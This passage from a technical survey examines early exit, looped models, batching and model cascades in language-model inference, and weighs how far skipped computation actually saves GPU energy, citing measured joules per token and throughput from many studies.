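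The computation needed to estimate uncertainty is a particular problem for the Bayesian version of the argument. Ensembles are among the best practical ways to estimate the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what a model has learned. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* for wider use of Bayesian methods, but acknowledge that ensembles of large language models take a lot of computation to train and run. They name scalability as the field's main obstacle. Some approximations need less computation. Meronen and colleagues confined theirs to the last layers, and Qendro (2022), in *Efficient, robust and uncertainty aware mobile health*, used the intermediate outputs of a single network as an ensemble. Both worked with much smaller networks than today's language models.

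### Varying computation without measuring uncertainty

Mixture-of-experts models also skip most of their weights, but they normally use the same number of experts for every token, regardless of confidence, so an obvious word takes as much arithmetic as a difficult one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exception, LongCat-Flash, in which some experts return their input unchanged. The router still selects a fixed number of experts per token, but a token sent to these experts needs less computation.

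*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) varies the amount of computing for each token. Each routed layer of the language model has a small router that scores every token. The highest-scoring tokens pass through the layer, and the rest skip it unchanged. In the best version, every second layer processed only 12.5% of tokens, so the model did about 56% of the usual number of layer calculations. Some of these models matched ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computing, and generated each token over 50% faster. Choosing the tokens at random gave much worse results, so the routers had learned something about which tokens matter.

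However, the method fixes the total computation in advance and only moves it between tokens within a text. The fixed total makes the method easier to run efficiently on current chips, but it also means that an easy text takes as much computation as a hard one of the same length. Ranking tokens also requires the whole text, which doesn't exist yet while the model is writing. Raposo and colleagues solved this by training a small predictor to guess whether each token would be among the highest-scoring, which it did with up to 99% accuracy.

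An older method lets the total vary too. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Graves let the network process each item repeatedly and added a "halting unit" that produces a number between 0 and 1 after every step. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after three steps. Its output is the weighted average of the three results, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2. During training, a penalty for each step discourages the network from continuing forever:

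training loss = prediction error + τ × (computation used)

The results depend heavily on τ, the penalty on computation, and Graves found no principled way to set it. With a suitable penalty, networks learned to take more steps on harder problems, though this did not necessarily save computation. In a sorting task, the best networks cut the error rate from about 12% to 6% but used about nine times as much computation as networks without the method.

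Neither method measures uncertainty. Training rewards computation that improves the predictions, so the network learns something closer to the expected benefit of computing more. In Graves's test on text from Wikipedia, extra steps improved the predictions only slightly overall, and the network used them mainly at spaces, commas and full stops, where a new word or clause was about to begin. It took no extra steps at two random ID numbers, where entropy was high because the digits were unpredictable. The disadvantage of these methods is that developers have to build them into the model and train it, whereas they can add a confidence threshold to a finished model.

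## Stopping at an early layer when the model is confident

With early exit, a language model makes predictions at intermediate layers as well as after the last one. If an intermediate prediction is confident enough, the software uses it and skips the remaining layers. When the model is serving a single user, this saves memory reads as well as arithmetic, because the chip doesn't fetch the skipped layers' weights. Early exit directly tests the third premise, that a system can cut computation where uncertainty is low without losing quality.

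### From image classifiers to text

For each token, the software repeats four steps:

1. It runs the next layer, or the next few.
2. An output head converts the result into a probability for every possible token.
3. The software calculates a confidence score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the model outputs the most likely token and stops. Otherwise the software returns to the first step, until it reaches the last layer, which always gives an answer.

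Suppose a 32-layer model can stop after layer 8, 16 or 24, with a confidence threshold of 0.8. If its confidence for a token is 0.35 at layer 8 and 0.84 at layer 16, it stops at layer 16 and skips half the layers for that token.

According to *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025), BranchyNet, an image classifier from 2016, was the first network to stop at an early layer when it was confident. It used entropy to measure confidence, so it could classify clear pictures at a side branch and send ambiguous ones on to later layers.

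*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied early exit to text generation with a method called CALM. The researchers compared three signals of confidence: the margin between the two most likely tokens, the similarity between one layer's result and the previous layer's, and a small classifier's prediction of whether the early token will match the final one. To measure how much a perfect signal could save, they let an eight-layer model exit as soon as its top token matched the last layer's, which a real system couldn't know in advance. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its news summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, against 38.32 with all eight layers. With real signals, CALM generated text up to three times as fast as the full model.

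These figures are historical and come from small models that Schuster and colleagues had trained to make predictions at every layer. LayerSkip (2024) applied early exit to the much larger Llama models. It also relies on extra training, and it combines early exit with speculative decoding, in which the full model checks the early predictions.

### Energy measured on a small device

The clearest measurements of energy come from image classifiers. If a classifier has only a few exits, a picture that just misses one has to continue to the next, but checking for an exit after every layer uses a lot of energy. *Predictive Exit* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that makes one early check, predicts from it where the picture will be able to exit, and runs only the exit at that layer. The system also lowers the chip's clock speed so that the work finishes just before the next picture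 is due.

They connected a current probe to a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, and ran a 19-layer classifier on it:

| Images | All layers (J) | Exits at fixed points (J) | Predictive Exit (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 1,196 | 452 | 385 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 1,198 | 915 | 497 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,209 | 874 | 492 |

Predictive Exit saved 59 to 68% of the energy, and accuracy fell by one or two points. On CIFAR-100, it removed only 24% of the arithmetic, and most of the energy saving came from running the chip at a slower clock speed, using the time freed by exiting early. A chip's voltage can fall along with its clock speed, and its circuits' power depends on voltage squared times clock speed, so doing the same work more slowly uses less energy.

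Li and colleagues also report savings of up to 72.9% for a server chip, calculated from separate power readings. The chip draws 218.5 watts at its highest clock setting and 59.2 at its lowest, which is 72.9% less. The figure is therefore the saving for a chip that runs at its lowest setting for the whole interval between pictures. This is realistic for a camera that takes pictures at regular intervals, but a busy chatbot server would use the spare time for the next request.

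### Gaps in the KV cache

An image classifier processes each picture independently, but a language model uses earlier tokens to process later ones. If the tenth token exits at layer 12 of 32, the KV cache has no keys and values for it in layers 13 to 32, and the eleventh token will need them if it runs through all 32 layers. *River-LLM* (2026) describes this as the fundamental difference between early exit in language models and in other networks.

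CALM fills the gap by copying the token's result from the exit layer to every skipped layer. Each skipped layer then computes its own keys and values from that result, which takes much less computation than running the layer in full. When Schuster and colleagues copied the finished keys and values instead, the summary score fell from 38 to 23.

Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, found that copying works less well on larger models and longer texts. Bae repeated the test with perfect exits, so that any loss came from the copied states alone. On summaries of chat dialogues, a small model lost 0.67 points and a large one lost 1.24. Another model lost 7.99 points on long summaries of news articles and 4.69 on long summaries of patents. Early exit was also often slower than running every layer, because it took time to compute probabilities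 for the whole vocabulary at each layer and to fill in the skipped layers.

Bae's alternative has a single early exit. Tokens that exit there wait until a later token needs the deeper layers, and then they all go through those layers together. The cache entries are therefore exact, not approximate. The extra tokens add little time because decode is memory-bound and the weights are read once for the whole group. But nearly every token still passes through every layer eventually, so this version saves memory reads but hardly any arithmetic.

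*River-LLM* lists other ways to handle the missing entries. The software can recompute them when a later token needs them, or restrict where tokens may exit so that the gaps don't matter. It can also leave the missing entries out of the calculation, but this lowers precision, and tokens must run through more layers to compensate. River-LLM itself uses an exit path that produces the missing entries as it runs. Serving many users at once adds another difficulty, because tokens in the same batch exit at different layers and systems such as DREX have to regroup them.

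### Thresholds with an error guarantee

A lower confidence threshold saves more computation but lets through more mistakes. Developers can try several thresholds on sample data and keep the one that saves the most computation with an acceptable loss of accuracy. However, that threshold may have met the limit on the sample by chance and may lose more accuracy on new data.

CALM adds a statistical guarantee:

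P(average difference from the full model ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

The operator chooses the tolerance δ and the acceptable risk ε, for example 0.05 for 95% certainty. The software then tests candidate thresholds on a set of calibration prompts. It accepts a threshold only if the results show, with that certainty, that the output from stopping early differs from the full model's output by at most δ on average. This test doesn't require labeled correct answers. A second version instead limits the loss of quality measured against reference answers.

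The guarantee covers the average over many prompts, so a single answer can still be much worse. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. When they don't, the loss can be larger than intended. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) tested a model that can stop after one to four passes through the same layers, using thresholds meant to lower accuracy by at most one point. One stopping rule lost 3.26 points on a set of questions about social situations that was not used to choose the thresholds. Pagadala's method for choosing thresholds had no formal guarantee, but a guarantee like CALM's would not have covered this case either.

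Bajpai and Hanawal's method, called UAT, adjusts the threshold while the system is in use. It also deals with confident errors, which are common in early layers. At the fourth of 24 layers in BERT-large, an older language model, about 12% of examples in a two-way classification task had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong answer. UAT therefore trains a small extra network to estimate how reliable each confidence score is, and multiplies the two:

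score = confidence × estimated reliability

A prediction with a confidence of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.6 scores 0.54, which is below a threshold of 0.7. UAT chooses among ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1. It tries each one, records the average score minus a small penalty for every layer used, and uses those with the best results more and more often. Because this doesn't require the correct answers, UAT can adjust the threshold as the input changes.

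On text generation tasks with the T5-large model, UAT was 2.10 times as fast as the full model, while CALM was 1.70 times as fast. UAT also lost less quality. On dialogue summaries, the full model scored 48.82, UAT 48.09 and CALM 46.73. When Bajpai and Hanawal added visual noise to photographs, UAT's captions stayed closer to the full model's quality than CALM's did.

UAT has a proven limit on its errors, but the proof assumes that the reliability estimates are accurate. The network that makes these estimates learns from data collected before deployment, so an unfamiliar kind of input could make them wrong too. The speed tests also ran one request at a time, on models much older than those in current chatbots.

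### Newer models leave less to skip

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary language models still have layers that can be skipped. Their oracle test runs every layer, converts each layer's result into scores for all possible tokens, and compares these with the final scores. The exit point is the first layer where the similarity reaches a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than five percentage points. They used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

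| Model | MMLU accuracy, all layers | MMLU accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% | 24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so skipping 0.18% of them means skipping one layer about every 17 tokens. A real system would use more computation to check its confidence than it would save by skipping so few layers. Even GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open model and the best in the test, lost five points of accuracy for a 7% saving.

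The likely reason is that longer training makes layers more specialised. In Llama 2, the intermediate predictions approach the final one gradually, starting in the early layers. In Llama 3 and the Qwen models, they stay far from it through most of the layers and converge only near the last. Wei and colleagues observed this change in Pythia, an open model whose developers published copies from different stages of training. Early in training, similarity to the final output rose almost linearly from layer to layer. By the end of training, it stayed low and nearly flat across the middle layers, which suggests that they were doing intermediate work and that the token was chosen in the last layers. Training a model to follow instructions pushed convergence to even later layers.

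However, the trend is uneven. Wei and colleagues also gave each model an adaptability score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of layers an exit would skip with the similarity of its output to the final one. Llama 2 7B scored 0.52 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.46, but two newer models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored 0.51 and 0.59. Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones of the same family, so results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may understate how well early exits would work in the largest ones.

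The test has two other weaknesses. Qwen2 7B answered 24% of the four-option MMLU questions correctly, which is no better than guessing, so its MMLU result can't be used to judge early exit. The oracle is not an upper limit, because it compares the scores of all tokens and can reject an exit even when the top token is already the one the full model would choose. An oracle like CALM's, which exits as soon as the top token matches, would have produced the same text as the full model in this set-up and might have skipped more layers. Wei and colleagues tried a version based on the ten most likely tokens, but not one based on the top token alone.

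More importantly, the oracle test covers only models that nobody had trained for early exit. LayerSkip's version of Llama 3 8B, which had such training, got a somewhat higher adaptability score than the original (0.54 against 0.46). But that score only measures how suitable a model is for early exit, and Wei and colleagues did not run the oracle test on LayerSkip.

### Models that repeat one block of layers

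Early exit is part of the design of some recent models. A looped model has one block of layers and runs each token through it several times, so every pass ends with the same layers that produce the final output. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a looped and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model halfway through their 16 layers of computation. About 65% of tokens had already converged on the final prediction in the looped model, and about 30% in the ordinary one.

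The best-known example is Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Ouro makes up to four passes. After each one, a small gate gives a probability of stopping, and the model exits once the accumulated probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops after two passes. In the last stage of the gate's training, Zhu and colleagues trained it to continue only where another pass noticeably improved the prediction, so it estimates the expected benefit of computing more.

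Other looped models stop when the output probabilities barely change from one pass to the next. The software can compare the model's internal numbers instead, which avoids computing probabilities for the whole vocabulary each time, as *Looped Transformers* (2026) points out. In Pagadala's tests on Ouro, a specially trained stopping rule saved no more than the simple comparison of probabilities, to within the margin of error.

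Ouro's released early-exit code saves no computing. It runs all four passes and then selects which one to use, because each pass has its own KV cache and later tokens may need the entries from every pass. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, solved this without retraining by letting a later token use an earlier token's last available entry when the entry for the current pass is missing. They tested the two models below on different sets of problems, and the averages include only generated tokens because prompts still went through all four passes.

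| Setting | Ouro 1.4B: average passes | Ouro 1.4B: solved at first attempt | Ouro 2.6B Thinking: average passes | Ouro 2.6B Thinking: solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes for every token | 2.00 | 35.8% | 2.00 | 48.9% |
| Early exit, low threshold | 2.39 | 59.5% | 2.24 | 58.4% |
| Three passes for every token | 3.00 | 60.5% | 3.00 | 61.8% |
| Early exit, higher threshold | 3.05 | 62.9% | 2.83 | 62.3% |
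| Four passes for every token | 4.00 | 64.2% | 4.00 | 62.1% |

With the higher threshold, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model made 29% fewer passes and solved as many problems as with all four passes. This saving is far larger than the fraction of a per cent that Wei and colleagues found for most recent models. But making three passes for every token would have saved 25% at almost the same score, so deciding token by token added little. It helped much more at the lower threshold, where making 12% more passes than a fixed two per token raised the score by almost ten points.

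The gain may be modest partly because Ouro's exits vary little. Most tokens leave after the second or third pass, usually the same one as the token before. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to a training penalty that pushes every token towards the same even spread of exit probabilities. They propose applying the penalty to the average of these probabilities over many tokens, so that easy tokens can leave early and hard ones late.

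Skipping passes can also make looped models faster. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, built serving software for these models and tested it on one H100. Output per second was 1.32 to 1.53 times as high as when running every pass for Ouro 1.4B, and 1.30 to 1.37 times as high for Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They did not measure electricity use. To reach the 1.53-fold gain, Ouro 1.4B must also average at most 4 / 1.53 = 2.6 of its four passes, and the results from Mishra and colleagues suggest that it would lose between one and five points at that depth.

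All these savings are relative to running every pass of the same looped model. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 billion, more than the 4-billion-parameter model that Ouro matches. At an average of 3.05 passes, the equivalent is 4.3 billion. For the larger version, early exit reduces the equivalent from 10.4 billion to 7.4 billion, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter model it matches. So far, early exit has mostly brought the arithmetic in these models down to about the level of the larger models they match. Their clearer advantage is that their weights take up about a third as much memory, which matters most on phones and other small devices.

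## When skipped calculations save electricity and when they do not

Researchers usually judge early exit by the share of layers or operations it skips. The argument's fourth premise is that skipping them also saves electricity, which is often only partly true on a chip that serves many users at once. Much of the energy of a decode step goes into reading the weights and keeping the chip running, and both are still needed for the other users' tokens when one confident token exits early.

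### How the batch sets the energy per token

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also tested a batch of one and found that energy per token varied much more. Both tested Qwen3 32B, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The H100 figures below are Verma's, from school mathematics problems, and the B200 figures are Chung and colleagues', from chat.

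| Requests in the batch | Chip | GPU energy per answer token (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H100 | 12.85 |
| 16 | H100 | 0.88 |
| 64 | H100 | 0.30 |
| 128 | B200 | 0.209 |
| 512 | B200 | 0.151 |

Multiplying the energy per token by the number of requests gives the energy of a whole step. On the H100, that is 12.9 joules for one request, 14.1 for sixteen and 19.2 for sixty-four. A straight line fits the three values closely:

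energy of a step ≈ 12.75 + 0.1 × (number of requests)

Processing 64 requests in one step takes 64 times as much arithmetic as processing one, but only 1.5 times as much energy. Each step uses a fixed 12.75 joules for reading the weights and for the power the chip draws regardless of workload. Dropping one of the 64 requests saves about 0.1 joules, a third of the average energy per request.

Suppose that 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers. The arithmetic falls by 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. But in a batch of 64, at least one token nearly always needs the remaining layers, so the chip still reads all the weights and the fixed part of the energy stays the same. The energy per token falls from 0.30 to about 0.23 joules, a saving of less than a quarter. This rough estimate overstates the saving, because the 0.1 joules for arithmetic include some prompt processing, which early exit during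 decode doesn't shorten.

### Fewer operations, more energy

Some changes reduce a model's arithmetic but increase its energy use. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 3 billion parameters per token, less than half as many as the ordinary Qwen3 8B. In Verma's tests, it used 6.67 joules per token with one request, compared with 4.70 for the 8B model, and 0.21 compared with 0.10 with sixty-four requests. Vellaisamy and colleagues found the same pattern in other mixture-of-experts models at low load. They suspect the causes are the work of routing tokens to experts and the many small calculations that leave most of the chip unused.

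Lower-precision arithmetic can also increase energy use. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 lets the chip calculate faster, but it adds conversion steps. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions used 13 to 56% more energy in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16 requests. With 65 to 256 requests, they used less energy in eleven of twelve comparisons.

A model can also use less electricity without skipping any calculations. FlashAttention-2 reorganises the part of the model that reads the KV cache so that less data moves through memory, without changing the model's arithmetic. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, it lowered the energy per token of a 3-billion-parameter model by 13 to 52%, with the largest saving for long prompts in a batch of sixteen.

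They also compared the energy of each request with what the chip would have used over the same time with the model loaded but idle. This idle energy made up a median of 52% of the total. It reached 79% for single requests with short prompts and ten-token answers, and fell to 31% for batches of sixteen with long ones. Idle energy depends only on time, so a method that skips calculations without finishing sooner can't reduce it.

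### Why a batch rarely exits together

Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) give the clearest analysis of early exit in batches in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*. They timed Llama 2 70B on an Nvidia GB200 chip. A decode step took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47, so removing two thirds of the requests would shorten the step by only about a tenth.

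To save more, the chip has to skip reading the deep layers' weights, and it can do that only if every token in the step exits early. If each of N tokens exits independently with probability p, all of them exit with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, this happens in about 19% of steps with 16 requests and about 0.1% with 64.

When reading weights takes nearly all the time, the speedup follows from how often the chip can skip the deep layers:

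speedup = 1 / (1 − share of steps that skip × share of layers skipped)

A single request that exits after a quarter of the model's layers in 90% of steps gains a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or 3.1. In a batch that can stop early only when every request is ready to exit, the 0.9 becomes 0.9^16 for 16 requests, assuming they exit independently, and the gain falls to 1.16. With 64 requests, there is no measurable gain.

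The software could make all the requests in a batch exit early or continue together. Liu and colleagues tried this with LayerSkip's version of Llama 2 13B, which could exit after layer 15 of 40. They set the threshold so that about half of tokens would exit there, and ran grade-school math problems in batches of 64 requests.

| Rule | Tokens that exit early | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | None | 26.4% |
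| Early exit, each request run alone | 50.7% | 21.6% |
| Batch exits only if all tokens are confident | 0.5% | 25.2% |
| Batch exits if most tokens are confident | 83.5% | 3.2% |
| Batch exits if any token is confident | 100% | 2.0% |

When a model processes several requests together, requiring all of them to agree before it skips calculations preserves quality but loses the energy saving. Letting the majority decide cut accuracy from 26.4% to 3.2%. About five points of that loss come from early exit itself, since it also lowered accuracy when the model ran each request alone. The other eighteen come from the vote, which made 17% of tokens exit early even though the model was unsure of them. A wrong token stays in the text, and every later token builds on it.

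### Skipping token by token

The alternative is to let each token skip layers separately while the rest of the batch continues. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) tested this in *vSkipper* with FlexiDepth, a modified Llama 3 8B in which small routers determine which layers each token skips. It skipped 8 of 32 layers on average, yet in an ordinary generation program it ran 21.0% slower than the unmodified model with one request and 14.6% slower with eight. Routing took more time than skipping saved with one request, and with eight the chip still had to run every layer that any token needed.

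Da and colleagues then rewrote the serving software so that it groups the tokens that skip a layer and the tokens that don't. A skipped token still writes its cache entry, and while decode is memory-bound, all it saves is the reading of its own conversation's cache at that layer. The software therefore skips layers only when the caches are large enough to repay the overhead:

break-even number of cached tokens = (extra time per step × memory bandwidth) / (bytes saved per cached token)

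On an Nvidia A100, the grouping adds 2.67 milliseconds to a step, and skipping saves about 32 kilobytes of reading per cached token. The saving outweighs the added time only above about 158,000 cached tokens, or about forty conversations of 4,000 tokens each.

On a fully loaded server, the new software completed 11.3% more mathematics requests per second than the ordinary model and 7.4% more on a set of harder reasoning tasks. A third test, on questions about long passages, showed no clear change. Da and colleagues also report that mathematics answers arrived 36.8% sooner on average. This is mostly because requests spent less time in the queue, which does not mean a similar saving in energy.

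Most of the gain on mathematics came from prefill, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, so skipping some of it directly shortens the work. The skipping model was also less accurate than the original, scoring 74.0% against 77.6% on mathematics and 59.5% against 67.9% on the reasoning tasks.

### Letting unsure tokens wait

Liu and colleagues' system, DREX, decides separately for each token whether to exit early, and it still avoids most reads of the deep layers' weights. When the model isn't confident enough about a token to exit, that token waits at the exit layer and its request pauses. The other requests keep generating tokens with only the shallow layers. Every few steps, the chip reads the deep weights once and finishes all the waiting tokens together.

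If the deep pass runs every seventh step in the same case, where 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, seven steps read the equivalent of 6 × 0.25 + 1 = 2.5 times the model's full weights. Some requests pause during these steps, so each produces an average of 5.2 tokens instead of seven. Without early exit, 5.2 tokens would take 5.2 full readings, so early exit reduces the weights read per token by a factor of about 2.1.

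DREX can also continue a request while it waits for a deep pass. It uses the exit layer's guess as the next token and checks it in the next deep pass. If the guess is wrong, DREX discards everything after it. With 40% of guesses correct, DREX ran Llama 2 70B 2.22 to 2.24 times as fast as without early exit. Skipping token by token, as vSkipper does, gained at most 7.0% on the same chip.

Liu and colleagues generated those exits with a random-looking rule that also decided which guesses were right, so the test measured the serving software but not the quality of the text. On real early-exit models, the results depended on the task. The models summarized news articles 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, with scores within 1.4 points of the full model's. The two larger models continued passages from books 1.11 to 1.49 times as fast, while the smallest ranged from 4% slower to 28% faster.

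DREX itself added no clear loss of quality in 42 comparisons, but the early-exit models lost up to 33 points on mathematics even without batching. Liu and colleagues name the models as the main limitation, because none they tested exits as often as the synthetic rule without a large loss of quality. This may be harder to fix in newer models, which have fewer layers that can be skipped. Output would also reach users less evenly, since on the 70B model the longest pauses within an answer were typically 2.6 times as long as without early exit.

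Skipping calculations token by token works much better when the chip is limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. When Liu and colleagues spread Llama 2 70B over two chips, they could fit 280 requests instead of 47, and this simpler method ran 1.63 times as fast as the full model. On an 8-billion-parameter model with 527 requests, it did about as well as DREX, and both almost doubled the speed. Operation counts are therefore a reasonable guide for prefill and for very large batches.

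### From speed to joules

These results all measure speed, and neither Da and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report electricity use. If the chip drew the same power throughout, running 2.23 times as fast would cut the energy per token by 55%. But power draw changes with the work, and Chung and colleagues found that it rises with batch size because more of the chip's circuits are active.

*HELIOS* (Kumar, Nag and colleagues, 2025), which describes an early-exit system for serving models, reports 1.48 times the throughput but only 1.10 times the energy efficiency, or about 9% less energy for the same work. The researchers tuned the system separately for each goal, so the two figures don't show how much energy a given speedup saves. Part of the gain also comes from switching between models to suit the task. Still, a 9% saving is far smaller than one would expect from the speedups.

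HELIOS first runs a few prompts to see where tokens usually exit, then loads the model only up to that layer. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so the batch stays together, and the chip never reads the missing weights. The freed memory made room for batches 3.7 times as large. However, most tokens no longer get an individual decision about when to exit. HELIOS loads more layers or switches to another model only when many tokens in a row fall short of the confidence threshold. Kumar and colleagues justify this with a test on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, in which at least 85% of the tokens predicted at the first exit matched those predicted at the final layer, whether or not the model was confident.

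### Savings a server can use

Ending an answer sooner saves more electricity than skipping some of the calculations in each step. Wang and colleagues found that each additional answer token used about 1.72 joules on an A100 GPU, so cutting 250 tokens would save about 430 joules, or 0.12 watt-hours.

Ending an answer early also saves energy on a busy server, because of continuous batching. When an answer ends 100 tokens early, its place in the batch goes to the next request in the queue, which then shares the fixed energy of each step. In Verma's test with 64 requests, the saving would be the full 0.30 joules per token, or 30 joules. If the queue is empty, the place stays vacant and the saving is nearer 10 joules. A token that exits at an early layer doesn't free a place, because its request still needs one in the next step. Avoiding a whole query saves even more, because it also removes the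 prefill and leaves free the memory its cache would have used.

A method therefore saves a substantial share of a busy server's electricity if it eliminates whole reads of the model's weights from memory, whole tokens or whole queries. It can also save electricity by finishing work sooner, but that saving depends on what the operator does with the free time.

Suppose an H100 draws 446 watts, as Verma measured with 64 requests, and a faster method cuts an hour's work to half an hour. If the chip then sits idle with the model loaded, at the 120 watts that Delavande and colleagues give for an idle H100, it uses 223 watt-hours for the work and 60 while idle, a saving of 37%. The saving would be 50% if the operator switched the chip off, or moved another machine's work onto it and switched that machine off. If new requests fill the half-hour, each answer uses less energy but the chip's total stays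 the same.

Chips waiting for work can use a large part of a service's energy. Lei and colleagues found that an L40S, a smaller Nvidia chip, drew about 110 watts with a program loaded but nothing to do, and about 35 watts with no program loaded. Chips in this loaded but idle state used 48% of the energy of serving jobs in the researchers' university cluster, and between 7 and 65% when the researchers replayed logs of requests to commercial services.

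Normally, eight chips shared the requests from one of these logs evenly. Lei and colleagues also tried sending the requests to only a few of the chips and lowering the clock speeds of the others. This cut total GPU energy to 56% of its original level, even though the model skipped no calculations. But the slowest 5% of answers took at least 80% longer with four busy chips and 93% longer with two. Adaptive computation could ease this trade-off, since shorter jobs leave more capacity on each busy chip.

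### Phones and other single-user devices

A phone or laptop usually serves one person, so it doesn't need to process requests in a batch, and the 3.1-fold speedup is possible in principle. Many published speedups are for this case because, according to Kumar and colleagues, existing early-exit systems handle one request at a time by default.

The share of energy saved is likely to be smaller than the share of layers skipped. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, with one request at a time, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used 2.47 times as much energy per token as one with 1 billion. The smaller model had 87.5% fewer weights but used only about 60% less energy. The study used data-centre chips, whose high idle power makes up much of the total. A phone's processor can drop to very low power as soon as it finishes, so its saving may be closer to proportional. On any device, deciding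 what to skip adds overhead, which slowed FlexiDepth by 21% with a single request.

When the model writes faster than the user reads, a phone could also use the time saved by early exits to run its chip more slowly, as Li and colleagues did with their image classifier.

A company that runs a large model on its own server for a handful of people would save more electricity by sharing a busy server than by skipping layers. Verma's H100 used 12.85 joules per token with one request at a time and 0.30 with 64 requests at once. If early exit saved energy in full proportion to the layers skipped, the single-request figure would fall to about 4.2 joules, still fourteen times the figure for 64 requests.

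## Dividing the work between a small model and a large one

If a small model can answer a query on its own, the large model doesn't have to run. Developers divide the work in three ways. In a cascade, the small model answers every query first, and the system passes the query to the large model if the small model's confidence is low. A router chooses one of the models before either generates any text. Both methods can lower the quality of answers because the small model handles some queries alone. In speculative decoding, the small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. The text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't drop.

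### When a cascade saves energy

Let c be the energy of a small-model answer as a fraction of a large-model answer, and d the share of queries that the system escalates to the large model. Every query uses c, and the escalated ones also use the large model's energy:

energy of the cascade = c + d

In a cascade, a small model runs on every query and passes a fraction d of them to a large model. If the small model uses a fraction c of the large model's energy per query, the cascade uses c + d times the energy of running the large model alone, so it saves energy only if d is below 1 − c. With c = 0.1 and d = 0.3, it uses 0.4 times as much energy, a saving of 60%.

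A small model can often do better if it reasons step by step, or if it answers several times and takes the most common answer. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) reports that such methods bring small models close to larger ones on a multiple-choice exam but use more energy. If the small model in the example answered five times, c would rise to 0.5, and the cascade would save only 20% at the same escalation rate.

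The effect on quality depends on the queries that the small model keeps:

loss of accuracy = (1 − d) × (large model's accuracy on kept queries − small model's accuracy on them)

Suppose the small model keeps 70% of queries and answers 90% of those correctly, while the large model would have answered 96% of them correctly. The cascade's overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.06, or 4.2 percentage points, lower than the large model's alone. Raising the confidence threshold is an inefficient way to recover that accuracy, because it sends the small model's less confident answers to the large model first. The most confident mistakes reach the large model only when the threshold is so high that most of the energy saving is gone.

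A router avoids running both models on the same query. If the router itself uses energy r, the total is r + (1 − d) × c + d, which is less than a cascade uses with the same d if r is below c × d. In the first example, that limit is 3% of the energy of a large-model answer. But a router has to judge a question without seeing any attempt at an answer. *SATER* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes cascades as generally more accurate and more adaptable to different tasks, though they need a complete first answer from the small model.

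Both formulas assume that the large model's energy falls in proportion to its number of queries, which may not be true for a small service. In Verma's tests, an H100 running a 32-billion-parameter model used about 19.2 joules per step with 64 requests. If a cascade removed 70% of them, the chip would still use about 14.7 joules per step for the remaining 19, or 77% as much. The small model would add 10% of the original energy, so the cascade would save only 13% instead of 60%. A large provider can avoid this by moving the remaining requests onto fewer chips, which keeps the batches full.

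### Cascades in tests

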